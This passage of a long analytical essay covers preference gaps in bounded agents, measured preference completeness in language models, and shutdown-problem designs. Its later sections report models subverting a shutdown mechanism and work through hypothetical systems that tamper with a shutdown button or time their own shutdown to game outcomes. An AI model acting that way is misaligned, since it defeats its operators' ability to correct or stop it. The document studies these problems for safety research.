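The objection seems right about a single series of choices that the agent foresees. Whichever acceptable outcome the agent reaches, some complete ranking puts that outcome at the top, so its behaviour in that series can't show that its preferences have a gap. Petersen's reply is right about new decisions, where the agent may choose differently unless something it turned down earlier prevents it.

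### When the agent cannot list its future options

Outside small examples, an agent can't write down the decision tree that these rules require. Hammond (2025) treats this as the normal case in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. He calls a tree enlivened when it gains branches that the agent's earlier model left out.

In Hammond's reading of Homer, naive sailors think they can either pass the Sirens' island and get home early or avoid it and get home late. They don't know that the singing will keep them there until they die. The sorceress Kirke adds this branch to Odysseus's decision tree, then adds the option of blocking everyone's ears with wax, and finally that of tying him to the mast so that he alone can listen. Learning of the danger changes the best first step from approaching the island to avoiding it, and the wax changes it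 back. The mast leaves the first step the same but makes the voyage better. The sailors could not have found these branches by doing more computation on their original tree.

Hammond's agent handles this in three steps. It builds a tree that stops where detailed modelling becomes impractical, and gives each cut-off point a number that estimates what the missing part is worth. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Before each later decision, it revises the tree. If the agent thinks that something unforeseen will happen with probability η, a branch is worth

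(1 − η) · v + η · v′

where v is its value if nothing unforeseen happens and v′ is the estimate for the part it can't model. Chess programs work in a similar way, searching some moves ahead and scoring the positions they reach.

Cutting the decision tree short saves a lot of work. An agent that looks five steps ahead at each of 30 two-way decisions considers at most 32 paths each time, or 960 in total, instead of about a billion. It will miss a gain that appears only at the sixth step, but complete preferences wouldn't prevent this. Petersen makes a similar point about an agent that takes A because it doesn't know that B would have led to A+. An agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

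Hammond doesn't show that this works for agents with gaps, because his agent's preferences are complete by construction. He defines preference by what the agent would choose from each pair, and counts the agent as indifferent if it would take either option. An agent with gaps would need several numbers or a range at each cut-off. The translator values B at 21 to 31. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unforeseen change, after which her position could be worth anything from 0 to 40. Her range for B then widens to 18.9–31.9, so it overlaps with the values of more alternatives. Limited foresight can therefore create new gaps as well as make existing ones harder to manage.

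### What a complete ranking would save

An agent could avoid some of this work by adopting a complete ranking at the start. The ranking has to be a proper completion, such as the average of the agent's utility functions. It can't treat every gap as a tie, because B would then tie with both A and A+, even though the agent prefers A+ to A. *Why Not Subagents?* also describes this conflict.

The table compares the methods. The planning figures are for five two-way decisions with a coin toss after each.

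| Method | Work | Avoids going from A+ to A | Finds the way from A to A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something better | one comparison per offer | yes | no |
| Record of options turned down | up to w comparisons per offer | yes | not reliably |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality, listing every plan | 2.1 billion plans | yes | yes |
| Complete ranking without planning | one comparison per offer | yes | not reliably |
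| Complete ranking with planning | 341 choices between two values | yes | yes |

An agent with a complete ranking still has to plan. If the ranking puts B below A, an agent that doesn't look ahead refuses B and never reaches A+. When there are no chance events, the tree also stays the same size, and 30 steps still lead to a billion outcomes. The ranking has a large advantage when there are chance events, because the agent can give each part of the tree a single number. It makes one choice at each of the 341 points in the tree where the five decisions occur.

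In another forum discussion, one participant claimed that for any capable agent with gaps, we can easily construct a similarly powerful and often simpler agent with complete preferences. This is largely right if we consider only computation. But the translator would then have to act on a ranking of A and B that she had no reason for, and she might pay a fee to exchange the better contract for the worse one.

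An agent with several utility functions can avoid most of the extra work without giving up its gaps for good if it plans each foreseeable series of choices with a weighted average of those functions. The average agrees with all its original preferences, so the agent never picks a plan that is worse than another by those preferences. When something unforeseen happens, it can go back to those preferences and plan with different weights. It then needs the record as well, because one set of weights might take it from A+ to B and the next from B to A. Checking the record adds at most w comparisons for each new option. Within each series, however, the agent behaves just as the first commenter predicted, and its gaps affect its choices only when it starts a new plan.

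## How complete the measured preferences of language models are

If limited computation causes preference gaps, agents with more computation should have fewer gaps. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are convenient for testing this because researchers can have them compare thousands of pairs of options for a few hundred dollars. Researchers can also compare stronger and weaker versions, and some models can answer either immediately or after writing out a long chain of reasoning.

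### Forced choices and a fitted utility function

Most of this work follows a method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models compare them as follows:

1. The prompt shows the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asks which it would prefer, and tells it to answer with only "A" or "B".
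2. The researchers repeat the question, also with the outcomes in reverse order, and record how often the model picks each one.
3. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selects the pairs whose answers are likely to be most informative.
4. The researchers fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ.

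The fitted model predicts how often the language model will pick x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two means are equal, the prediction is 50%.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by a model's average confidence in picking one option, which also rose with size. They interpret this rise as a form of emerging completeness, but acknowledge that confident choices could still be arranged at random.

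Confidence is a poor measure of completeness in the sense used here. An agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences, yet it would get the lowest possible confidence score. An agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes could get the highest score by always choosing whichever comes first alphabetically.

### What a forced choice hides

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" will produce a choice whether or not it has a preference. Even a good fit doesn't rule out gaps. Suppose an agent always takes Raz's lawyer with a raise over the lawyer without one, has a gap between either of them and the clarinettist, and tosses a coin when it has to choose across the gap. A Thurstonian model can come close to this behaviour:

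| Option | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lawyer with a raise | 1 | 0.3 |
| Clarinettist | 0 | 10 |

It predicts that the agent picks the raise over no raise 99% of the time, the lawyer over the clarinettist 50% of the time, and the lawyer with a raise over the clarinettist 54% of the time. These percentages are nearly right, but the means rank the clarinettist equal to the worse-paid lawyer, and the agent never ranked them equal. Random choices can't be predicted, so the better predictions for larger models are some evidence that those models have fewer gaps in their preferences. But the predictions could also be better because larger models settle such gaps by a fixed habit.

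Refusals can disappear in the same way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also fits a Thurstonian model, and it counts any answer that doesn't select an option as half a vote for each option, so a language model that declined to choose would look the same as one that was indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, have a measure that they call a completeness index. They ask models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with figures of 12% and 20%. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The index adds up the probabilities of the permitted answers:

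completeness index = Σ P(i), for every answer i on the menu

If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.55, "B" 0.44 and all other tokens 0.01 together, the index is 0.99. It would also be 0.99 if "A" and "B" each had a probability of 0.495. The index measures only how likely the model is to give one of the permitted answers.

Language models can score high on Buchanan and Foster's measure of completeness without ranking options consistently. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse and told them to answer "1" or "2". These two tokens averaged a combined probability of at least 98% in every model, and over 99.9% in three of them. The models' preferences were therefore almost perfectly complete by Buchanan and Foster's measure, but presenting the same wrongs in the opposite order usually changed the resulting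 rankings.

Other researchers have given models the option of not choosing. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares answers to similar questions on two scales. GPT-4o seemed to rank countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it consistently valued all lives equally when a fifth, neutral point was available. If that answer is sincere, GPT-4o is indifferent and its preferences over these pairs are complete, but the forced choices gave the wrong ranking. GPT-4o may instead have learned that valuing all lives equally is the acceptable answer.

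In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total. "Depends" suggests a missing preference more than indifference, but it is also a sensible reply to a question that leaves out the circumstances. The models then faced dilemmas that described a situation in detail. Some versions of Mistral-3-8B still gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, while LLaMA-3.1 and LLaMA-4 mostly picked a side.

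The neutral answers seem to be informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values using only its decisive answers, and compared this ranking with the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.7. It was about 0.2 when the ranking came from comparisons in which the model had to choose one value over another, so much of the preference measured in those comparisons was apparently noise.

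Developers also often collect training data by forced choice, asking people which of two answers is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational. Training on such data could also teach a model to sound decisive about pairs that the people could not rank.

### More capable models

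Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required models to act on their choices. Each of 20 models was given 900 pairs of questions, most from the website Quora, and had to answer the one it picked. It was also given 720 pairs of tasks from GDPval, a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, and began the one it picked. Wang and colleagues then compared the results with each model's score on an index of general capability.

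On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51), meaning that their fitted probabilities of choosing an option were further from 50%. More capable models also had stronger preferences on the work tasks (0.55). But some weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues removed the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 on the Quora questions. On the work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

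Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because choices that run in a circle are incoherent whatever causes them. Keeping the biased models is also useful for studying completeness, because picking by position is what we would expect from an agent that has no preference and falls back on a default, as David does when he takes the nearest can of chickpeas. If weaker models pick by position more often, they may have more ties or gaps in their preferences, or they may just be worse at reading the second option. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

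Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that models did not improve steadily with scale. They took 100 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making 100 seven-rung ladders. A hypothetical ladder about press freedom could run from total censorship to full legal protection. Each model compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed the strict monotonicity test for a given statement if it never chose a higher rung over that statement less often than a lower one.

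The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the tests on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. The lowest score came from a model without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the configurations compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so most of them could identify the better rung. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models with reasoning off, the smallest passed 25.3% of the tests, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0%.

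A model that prefers a rung to some statement should also prefer every better rung to it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude from low scores on this test that the models' values are incoherent. That conclusion follows if each choice expresses a preference. But if a model has a gap between the statement and several rungs, it can choose the statement over a better rung and a worse rung over the statement without contradicting any preference it has. An agent that tossed a coin on all 20 trials at all seven rungs would fail the test more than 99% of the time, so low scores may be partly due to gaps.

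Ajayi and colleagues object that the models usually picked the same option in nearly all 20 trials, which doesn't look like tossing coins. But they ran the models at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes its most probable next token, so a model that leaned towards an option by 51 to 49 would choose it almost every time. Scores also differed by subject. With reasoning off, models passed 68% of the tests about saving lives and species, but only 40% of those about religion and 38% of those about personal freedom. Gaps in preferences between competing values would produce this pattern, but so would models reproducing disagreements in their training data, which is the explanation Ajayi and colleagues prefer.

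The results seem to conflict with those in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, where fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved (an average rank correlation of 0.9998). But numbers are easier to order than degrees of freedom, and each set of fitted utilities combines thousands of answers, so occasional reversals cancel out. Ajayi and colleagues test every rung against one statement at a time and count a single reversal as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues mostly compare unrelated outcomes. Many of these are probably far apart in value, which makes cycles less likely. More capable models may be better at comparing such outcomes without being much better at comparing ones that are close in value.

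### More time to reason

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each passed the strict test and how often its choices had a statistically detectable trend across the rungs.

| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
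| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The three GPT-5.4 models scored 17 to 33 percentage points higher with reasoning, and the smallest with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. Reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it.

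The gains may overstate the benefit, because a model also passes the strict test if its choices never change from rung to rung. With reasoning on, detectable trends became less common in all six models, which suggests that more of their curves were flat. A curve is flat if the other statement is far better or worse than everything on the ladder, or if the model has a gap and always settles it the same way.

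Reasoning could also explain part of the trend that Wang and colleagues attribute to capability. The six models with the lowest capability scores all answered without reasoning, while six of the top seven reasoned always or when they judged it useful. The evidence suggests that, other things being equal, more computation tends to make a model's choices more consistent. It doesn't show that computation fills gaps in the model's preferences, because a model that had learned a consistent rule for choosing where it has no preference would also score better on these measures.

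Mahajan and colleagues compared the choices language models make between values with the choices they make in dilemmas. Among 16 models with a known capability score, more capable models were no more consistent across the two when both choices were forced. When the models could give neutral answers about the values, consistency improved with capability (a rank correlation of 0.58). One possible explanation is that more capable models are better at recognizing which comparisons they have no firm preference about. They would then have gaps or ties in their preferences that a forced choice makes harder to see.

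### Choices that no single ranking explains

In a Thurstonian model, inconsistent answers come from noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The language models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

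If an agent has one ranking and the same kind of independent noise affects every item, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly all the combinations of model and task that Chawla and colleagues tested broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed.

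The rule doesn't quite apply to the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, since they let the noise differ between outcomes. Its predictions in the career example, 99%, 50% and 54%, break the rule. But some of the observed choices contradict both models. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No fixed set of means can make each of these the more likely choice.

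Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings and draws one of them for each answer. Suppose it has three, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and uses each a third of the time. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although every ranking is transitive. On the dilemmas about the runaway car, one ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers, while it took about five for DeepSeek-R1 14B's and about 2.6 for humans'. Mixtures like these often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

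A mixture of rankings can describe lasting gaps in an agent's preferences or comparisons it has not resolved. An agent with several rankings resembles one with several utility functions, which has a preference only where all the functions agree, so the pairs on which its rankings disagree can be read as gaps. But the same structure appeared for city populations, which have right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This disagreement reflects confused knowledge, which better information or more careful thought could fix.

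Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures. They took one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, from an earlier study and grouped them into six levels of severity. With two orders of presentation and five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They took the probabilities of the two answers directly from the models, without any reasoning, and tested three patterns:

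| Pattern | Sets that fit |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

Random choices would fit the first pattern in only about 0.2% of sets, so the models were far from random. But few applied a ranking firmly. DeepSeek V3.2 followed a ranking in 9 of its 12 sets but never reached 90% throughout a set, while GPT-5.2 reached 90% throughout in 6 of 12. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 cases.

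When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini, one of the four, had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. Averaging hid the effects of wording and order, which may partly explain why mixtures did better for Chawla and colleagues. Their mixture model has no term for presentation order, so some of the rankings it finds may reflect the layout of the question.

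### Tests that could find gaps

Ties and gaps look the same in a single choice, so a test for gaps has to combine several kinds of evidence. The table shows what to expect if a model compares A with B repeatedly and chooses at random or by position when it has no preference.

| The model's attitude | Repeated choices | After a small improvement to A | After more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | A in both orders | still A | still A |
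| Indifferent | vary by chance or position | A | still vary, without the improvement |
| Unresolved comparison | vary by chance or position | may still vary | settle on one option |
| Lasting gap | vary by chance or position | may still vary | still vary |

Researchers should repeat each choice at a temperature above zero and examine the results for each option order and wording separately before averaging them. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent within each order, so its bias is visible only when the orders are compared.

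Ajayi and colleagues' ladders already provide the small improvements. If a model is indifferent between a statement and one rung, it should choose every higher rung over the statement and the statement over every lower rung. If its choices vary by chance or with the order of the options across several consecutive rungs, that suggests a gap in its preferences, and the number of those rungs measures the gap's width.

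An option to decline would make gaps in models' preferences easier to see, if the models use it properly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models about other agents' incomplete preferences. The models often gave a ranking that didn't follow from the information. For example, they ranked bundles by the best item in each, even when this put a single item above a bundle of 20. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini-2.5-Pro, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet then sometimes chose it when the ranking did follow. A test should therefore include pairs with an obvious answer, to catch models that decline too readily. It should also offer separate answers for "equal", "cannot rank" and "need more information". A small penalty for declining, like the one Gerasimou used with people, would discourage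 evasion.

The effect of thinking time is the hardest part to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues compared only reasoning on and off. Testing progressively longer reasoning limits would show whether a gap keeps shrinking or stops. Each limit also needs many separate runs. If a model reasons at length and always chooses the same option, it has probably resolved the comparison, although it may have adopted a convenient rule. If half of its long runs end with a confident argument for A and half with one for B, thinking produces a choice each time but doesn't reveal a preference the model already had.

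## What follows for capable AI systems and for designs that rely on gaps

Tests on current language models cannot show whether much more capable systems will have preference gaps. Some AI researchers think that a general argument about exploitation can:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a certain loss.
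2. Developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will put a great deal of work into making advanced AI capable, and accepting certain losses makes a system less capable.
3. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximized expected utility.

Completeness is one of the axioms, so on this view capable systems will have no gaps in their preferences. Limited computation would then justify gaps only temporarily, and any safety measure that relied on them would stop working as systems improved.

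Step 1 doesn't hold for every axiom. An agent that won't accept any risk of a particular disaster violates continuity. It will pay a cent to avoid a 10% chance of the disaster, and the same cent to avoid a 1% or 0.001% chance. This may be unwise, but each cent buys the agent a little safety, so it never suffers a sure loss. An agent with gaps in its preferences violates completeness, but it can also avoid sure losses by following a rule like Petersen's.

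To be informative, the conclusion also needs some independent limit on what counts as a different option. Suppose a system pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but we can also say that it most values a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. With enough freedom in describing the options, we can fit a utility function to any behaviour, including that of a system with gaps.

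### What full immunity would cost

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the prediction. One of its reasons comes from the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

The benefits are limited because a system loses nothing from trades that nobody offers. To exploit a system with cyclic preferences about rare minerals, somebody has to know about the cycle, want to profit from it and own the minerals. Most real exploitation doesn't depend on such cycles either. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and governments threaten force. All of these can succeed against a perfect expected utility maximizer.

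One drawback of removing the last cycle from a system's preferences is that it takes effort developers could have spent on something else. If they want to protect the system's money, teaching it about the stock market may do more good. Companies seem to make a similar trade-off. Majority voting can give a board of three directors cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are transitive, yet many boards in competitive industries still vote this way.

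A second problem arises when an AI system trains its successor. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences can't have all three of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the first system would consider a change for the worse.

This second cost doesn't apply to gaps. If the first system has a gap between A and B, and its successor ranks A above B, the successor may pay a small fee to exchange B for A. But the first system usually has no preference between B and A minus the fee, so it has no reason to object. The case against full immunity is therefore weaker for completeness than for transitivity. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when used to model how AI systems will behave. His case is against perfect compliance with all the axioms,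 and it gives little reason to expect capable systems to have gaps in particular.

### Behaving as if maximizing

The third cost is computation. Defenders of the prediction often point out that a system doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as it behaves as if it did. Van Rooij and colleagues (2018) and Bossaerts and colleagues (2018) argue that this doesn't avoid the problem:

1. Choosing the option with the highest expected utility is a computational problem, with a situation as the input and an option as the output.
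2. For many utility functions and finely described options, no fast method solves this problem in every case.
3. A system that always chose the best option in a reasonable time would be such a method, whatever went on inside it.
4. So no realistic system always behaves as if it maximized expected utility.

Camara's risk-averse investor, for example, has 2⁵⁰ possible portfolios if she can buy or reject each of 50 assets. A neural network trained on millions of past portfolios doesn't check every possible one. But if it always found the best portfolio quickly, however many assets there were, Camara's result would imply that P = NP.

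Bales doesn't regard this as decisive. A system can describe its options more coarsely. If the investor only decides which of ten industries to invest in, she has 1,024 portfolios and can easily compare them all, though she can no longer buy a good bank's shares without a bad bank's. A system can also approximate the best choice, or do so only in the situations it is likely to meet. Bales thinks a weaker prediction may still hold, that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, especially where the risk is serious.

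Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also appeal to intractability to conclude that maximizing expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that capable systems will have gaps. The investor's network still picks a portfolio when it misses the best one. It may make mistakes, choose partly at random, or follow a simple complete ranking that doesn't quite fit its goal. Developers may well prefer a system that is usually right to one that often leaves options unranked.

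### Designing a system to have gaps

If neither rationality nor competition forces AI systems to have complete preferences, developers can choose to build systems with gaps in their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to do so. The first is faithfulness to the people a system serves. If someone has no preference between two careers, an assistant that ranks one higher may steer her towards it before she has made up her mind. The second is safety, because maximizers of many different utility functions have reasons to seek power and avoid being shut down.

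The best-known proposal of this kind is in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). The problem is to create an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition makes the first two hard to meet, because an agent that pursues goals will often achieve more if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

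Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to the agent's shutdown. Suppose such an agent runs a factory, and its operators may shut it down on Wednesday or on Friday. Among trajectories that end on the same day, it prefers those in which the factory produces more. But it has no preference between any trajectory that ends on Wednesday and any that ends on Friday.

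Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a system that ranked 14 tonnes by Wednesday exactly equal to 26 tonnes by Friday would prefer 15 tonnes by Wednesday to 26 by Friday, and so might try to get itself shut down early. If the system instead has a gap between the two original options, the extra tonne doesn't create a preference.

To train such agents, Thornley suggests giving them lower reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. A small invented version shows how this could work. The system goes through two rounds and chooses a short or a long trajectory in each. It earns up to 1 point per round, depending on how close it comes to the best possible output for the length it chose, but a second round of the same length earns only 0.9 times as much. Suppose it does perfect work, can't remember the first round, and chooses the short trajectory with probability p. On average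 it then earns

2 − 0.1 · (p² + (1 − p)²)

The reward comes to 1.9 points if the system always chooses the same length and 1.95 if it chooses each length half the time. This favours good work within a length and random choice between lengths. Output counts only relative to what is possible at the chosen length, so improving the long trajectory doesn't make the system choose it more often. An agent with a gap should behave this way, whereas an indifferent agent would choose the improved trajectory more often.

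Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea from shutdown to all the contexts in which an assistant might work. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for carrying out an easy instruction and 2 for a difficult one, and tries to maximize its total. Even if it follows every instruction, it has a reason to talk its user into giving easier ones. To avoid this, they would give the assistant a complete ranking of the trajectories that share the same sequence of contexts, and no preference between trajectories with different sequences. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale, and that systems with sufficiently narrow tasks may not need it.

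### Whether a system would fill its own gaps

A gap designed into a system's preferences is useful only if the system keeps it. In an online post, two AI researchers argued that the system would not keep it, because an agent with gaps can gain by committing itself to trades that complete its preferences. One of them had previously argued that agents could keep such gaps without harm.

Suppose a system prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. In 20% of cases it starts with A and gets an offer of B, and in 80% it starts with B and gets an offer of A+. If it trades only for something strictly better, it refuses both offers. It could instead commit itself in advance to another policy:

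| Policy | Ends with A | Ends with B | Ends with A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Accept both trades | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Accept B for A always, and A+ for B one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The system can't rank the second policy against the first, because the second gives it A+ much more often but B much less often. The third policy leaves the chance of B unchanged and replaces A with A+, so it is better than refusing. To carry it out, the system can draw a random number at the start and from then on act as if its preferences had no gaps. One time in four, it acts as if it ranked A+ above B and B above A. Otherwise, it acts as if A+ and B were tied above A.

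Thornley replied that the gain depends on the rule of trading only for something strictly better. A system that plans ahead can choose the third policy without changing its preferences, and its gaps may still matter for decisions outside the plan. A system that doesn't foresee the offers has no reason to commit itself. Its developers may foresee the offers, but they can leave the gaps in place if they want them. He conceded that training might still favour complete preferences, whatever the developers wanted.

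This seems a good answer to the claim that a system *must* fill its gaps, but it doesn't show that the system will keep them. He conceded that filling a gap wouldn't lead a system to do anything it currently disprefers, which is also why the AI system in the earlier example didn't object to its successor's more complete ranking. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences from change, but this reason doesn't extend to gaps. Developers could try to train the system to value keeping its current preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

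Limited computation adds to the problem for designs that rely on gaps in a system's preferences. Planning takes less work with a complete ranking, so a system short of computation has a practical reason to adopt one. It also has some reason to keep its gaps, since each new preference could create a cycle that it lacks the computation to find. But the system can easily avoid this risk by adopting the average of its own utility functions, which can't create a cycle.

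A critic in the same discussion first claimed that an agent would complete its preferences if given the chance, and would even pay to do so. He later withdrew this objection for agents that plan ahead, because they already avoid the losses that completion would prevent. But he also described a case in which planning ahead defeats the purpose of the gaps in their preferences.

In the factory case, the system learns on Monday whether the week will be good, which has a 90% probability, or poor. It can then shut itself down or keep running. It prefers running in a good week to running in a poor one, but has no preference between shutting down and running in either kind of week. At first it chooses at random, shutting down half the time.

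| Policy | Runs in a good week | Runs in a poor week | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at random half the time | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Shut down in every poor week and in 44.4% of good ones | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The second policy keeps the chance of a shutdown at 50% but replaces the poor weeks in which the system runs with good ones. If the system plans ahead, it will choose this policy and deliberately cause its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news. Thornley reportedly lists this behaviour as a limitation of his proposal. The gaps stop the system from caring whether it shuts down, but it can still use the shutdown to improve its results in runs of other lengths.

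### Gaps from limits and gaps by design

Proposals like Thornley's need AI systems to have gaps in particular places. Limited computation produces gaps without any special training, but they occur wherever a comparison is hard, so they may not be where the proposals need them.

Suppose the factory system is considering three plans. Plans P and Q run until Friday and would produce 20 and 26 tonnes. Plan R ends with a shutdown on Wednesday and would produce 14. The system prefers more output to less, and the only gaps in its preferences come from limited computation. With little computation, it can tell that P will produce 15–25 tonnes, Q 21–31 and R 10–18. With more, the ranges shrink to 17.5–22.5, 23.5–28.5 and 13–15. It prefers one plan to another only if their ranges don't overlap.

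| Pair | Little computation | More computation | What the proposal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (same length) | gap | prefers Q | prefers Q |
| P and R (different lengths) | gap | prefers P | gap |
| Q and R (different lengths) | prefers Q | prefers Q | gap |

With little computation, the system can't choose between P and Q, though its operators want it to. But it does prefer Q to R, which gives it a reason to resist a shutdown on Wednesday. The gap between P and R is where the operators want one, but only by luck, and more computation closes it. Operators who had tested only P and R might conclude that the system was safe, then find it resisting shutdown after a hardware upgrade.

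Now suppose the system compares output only when two plans end at the same time. With little computation it still can't rank P against Q, but more computation closes that gap and makes the system more useful. The gaps between R and the other two plans remain, even if R's output rises from 14 tonnes to 40, because R ends at a different time. These gaps last and are in the right places because of the rule, not because of the system's limits. The rule also takes very little computation, since the system only has to check when each plan ends.

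Real plans rarely have a certain length, so the system also needs a rule for gambles. Suppose it can spend a tonne of output to interfere with the button, which would lower the chance of a Wednesday shutdown from 50% to 10%:

| Action | Output if it stops on Wednesday | Output if it stops on Friday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 14 | 26 | 20 |
| Interfere with the button | 13 | 25 | 23.8 |

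A system that maximizes average output will interfere with its shutdown button, while one that never takes an action that does worse than an alternative whenever shutdown occurs will leave the button alone. This second rule fits the idea behind the preference gaps but doesn't follow from them, so developers have to instil it separately. Limited computation can also make the rule hard to apply, since the system may be unable to work out how its actions affect when it is shut down.

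Developers of neural networks have to train such a rule into the system because they can't write it in directly, and the training may produce a different kind of gap from the one they want. A system might choose randomly between short and long trajectories because it has learned not to compare them, or because it can't yet tell which is better. Both kinds of system could earn the same reward. To tell them apart, developers would have to make one trajectory much better and give the system much more time to think. Current tests of language models aren't good enough to identify lasting gaps.

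### Gaps in the preferences of the people AI serves

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a different argument for incompleteness, which is that people's preferences have gaps and an AI system has to represent those gaps correctly. In the paper's model, a robot assists a woman and learns her preferences from her past choices. It can carry out a new action at once, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either approves the action or switches the robot off.

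The model allows for two kinds of gap. The woman may have a single utility function but be unable to notice differences of up to, say, 2 units. She then can't rank an option worth 10 against one worth 11, but prefers one worth 14 to either. Or she may have two utility functions that disagree, and then she can't rank the options however large the differences are. Only the second kind counts as proper incomparability in the paper.

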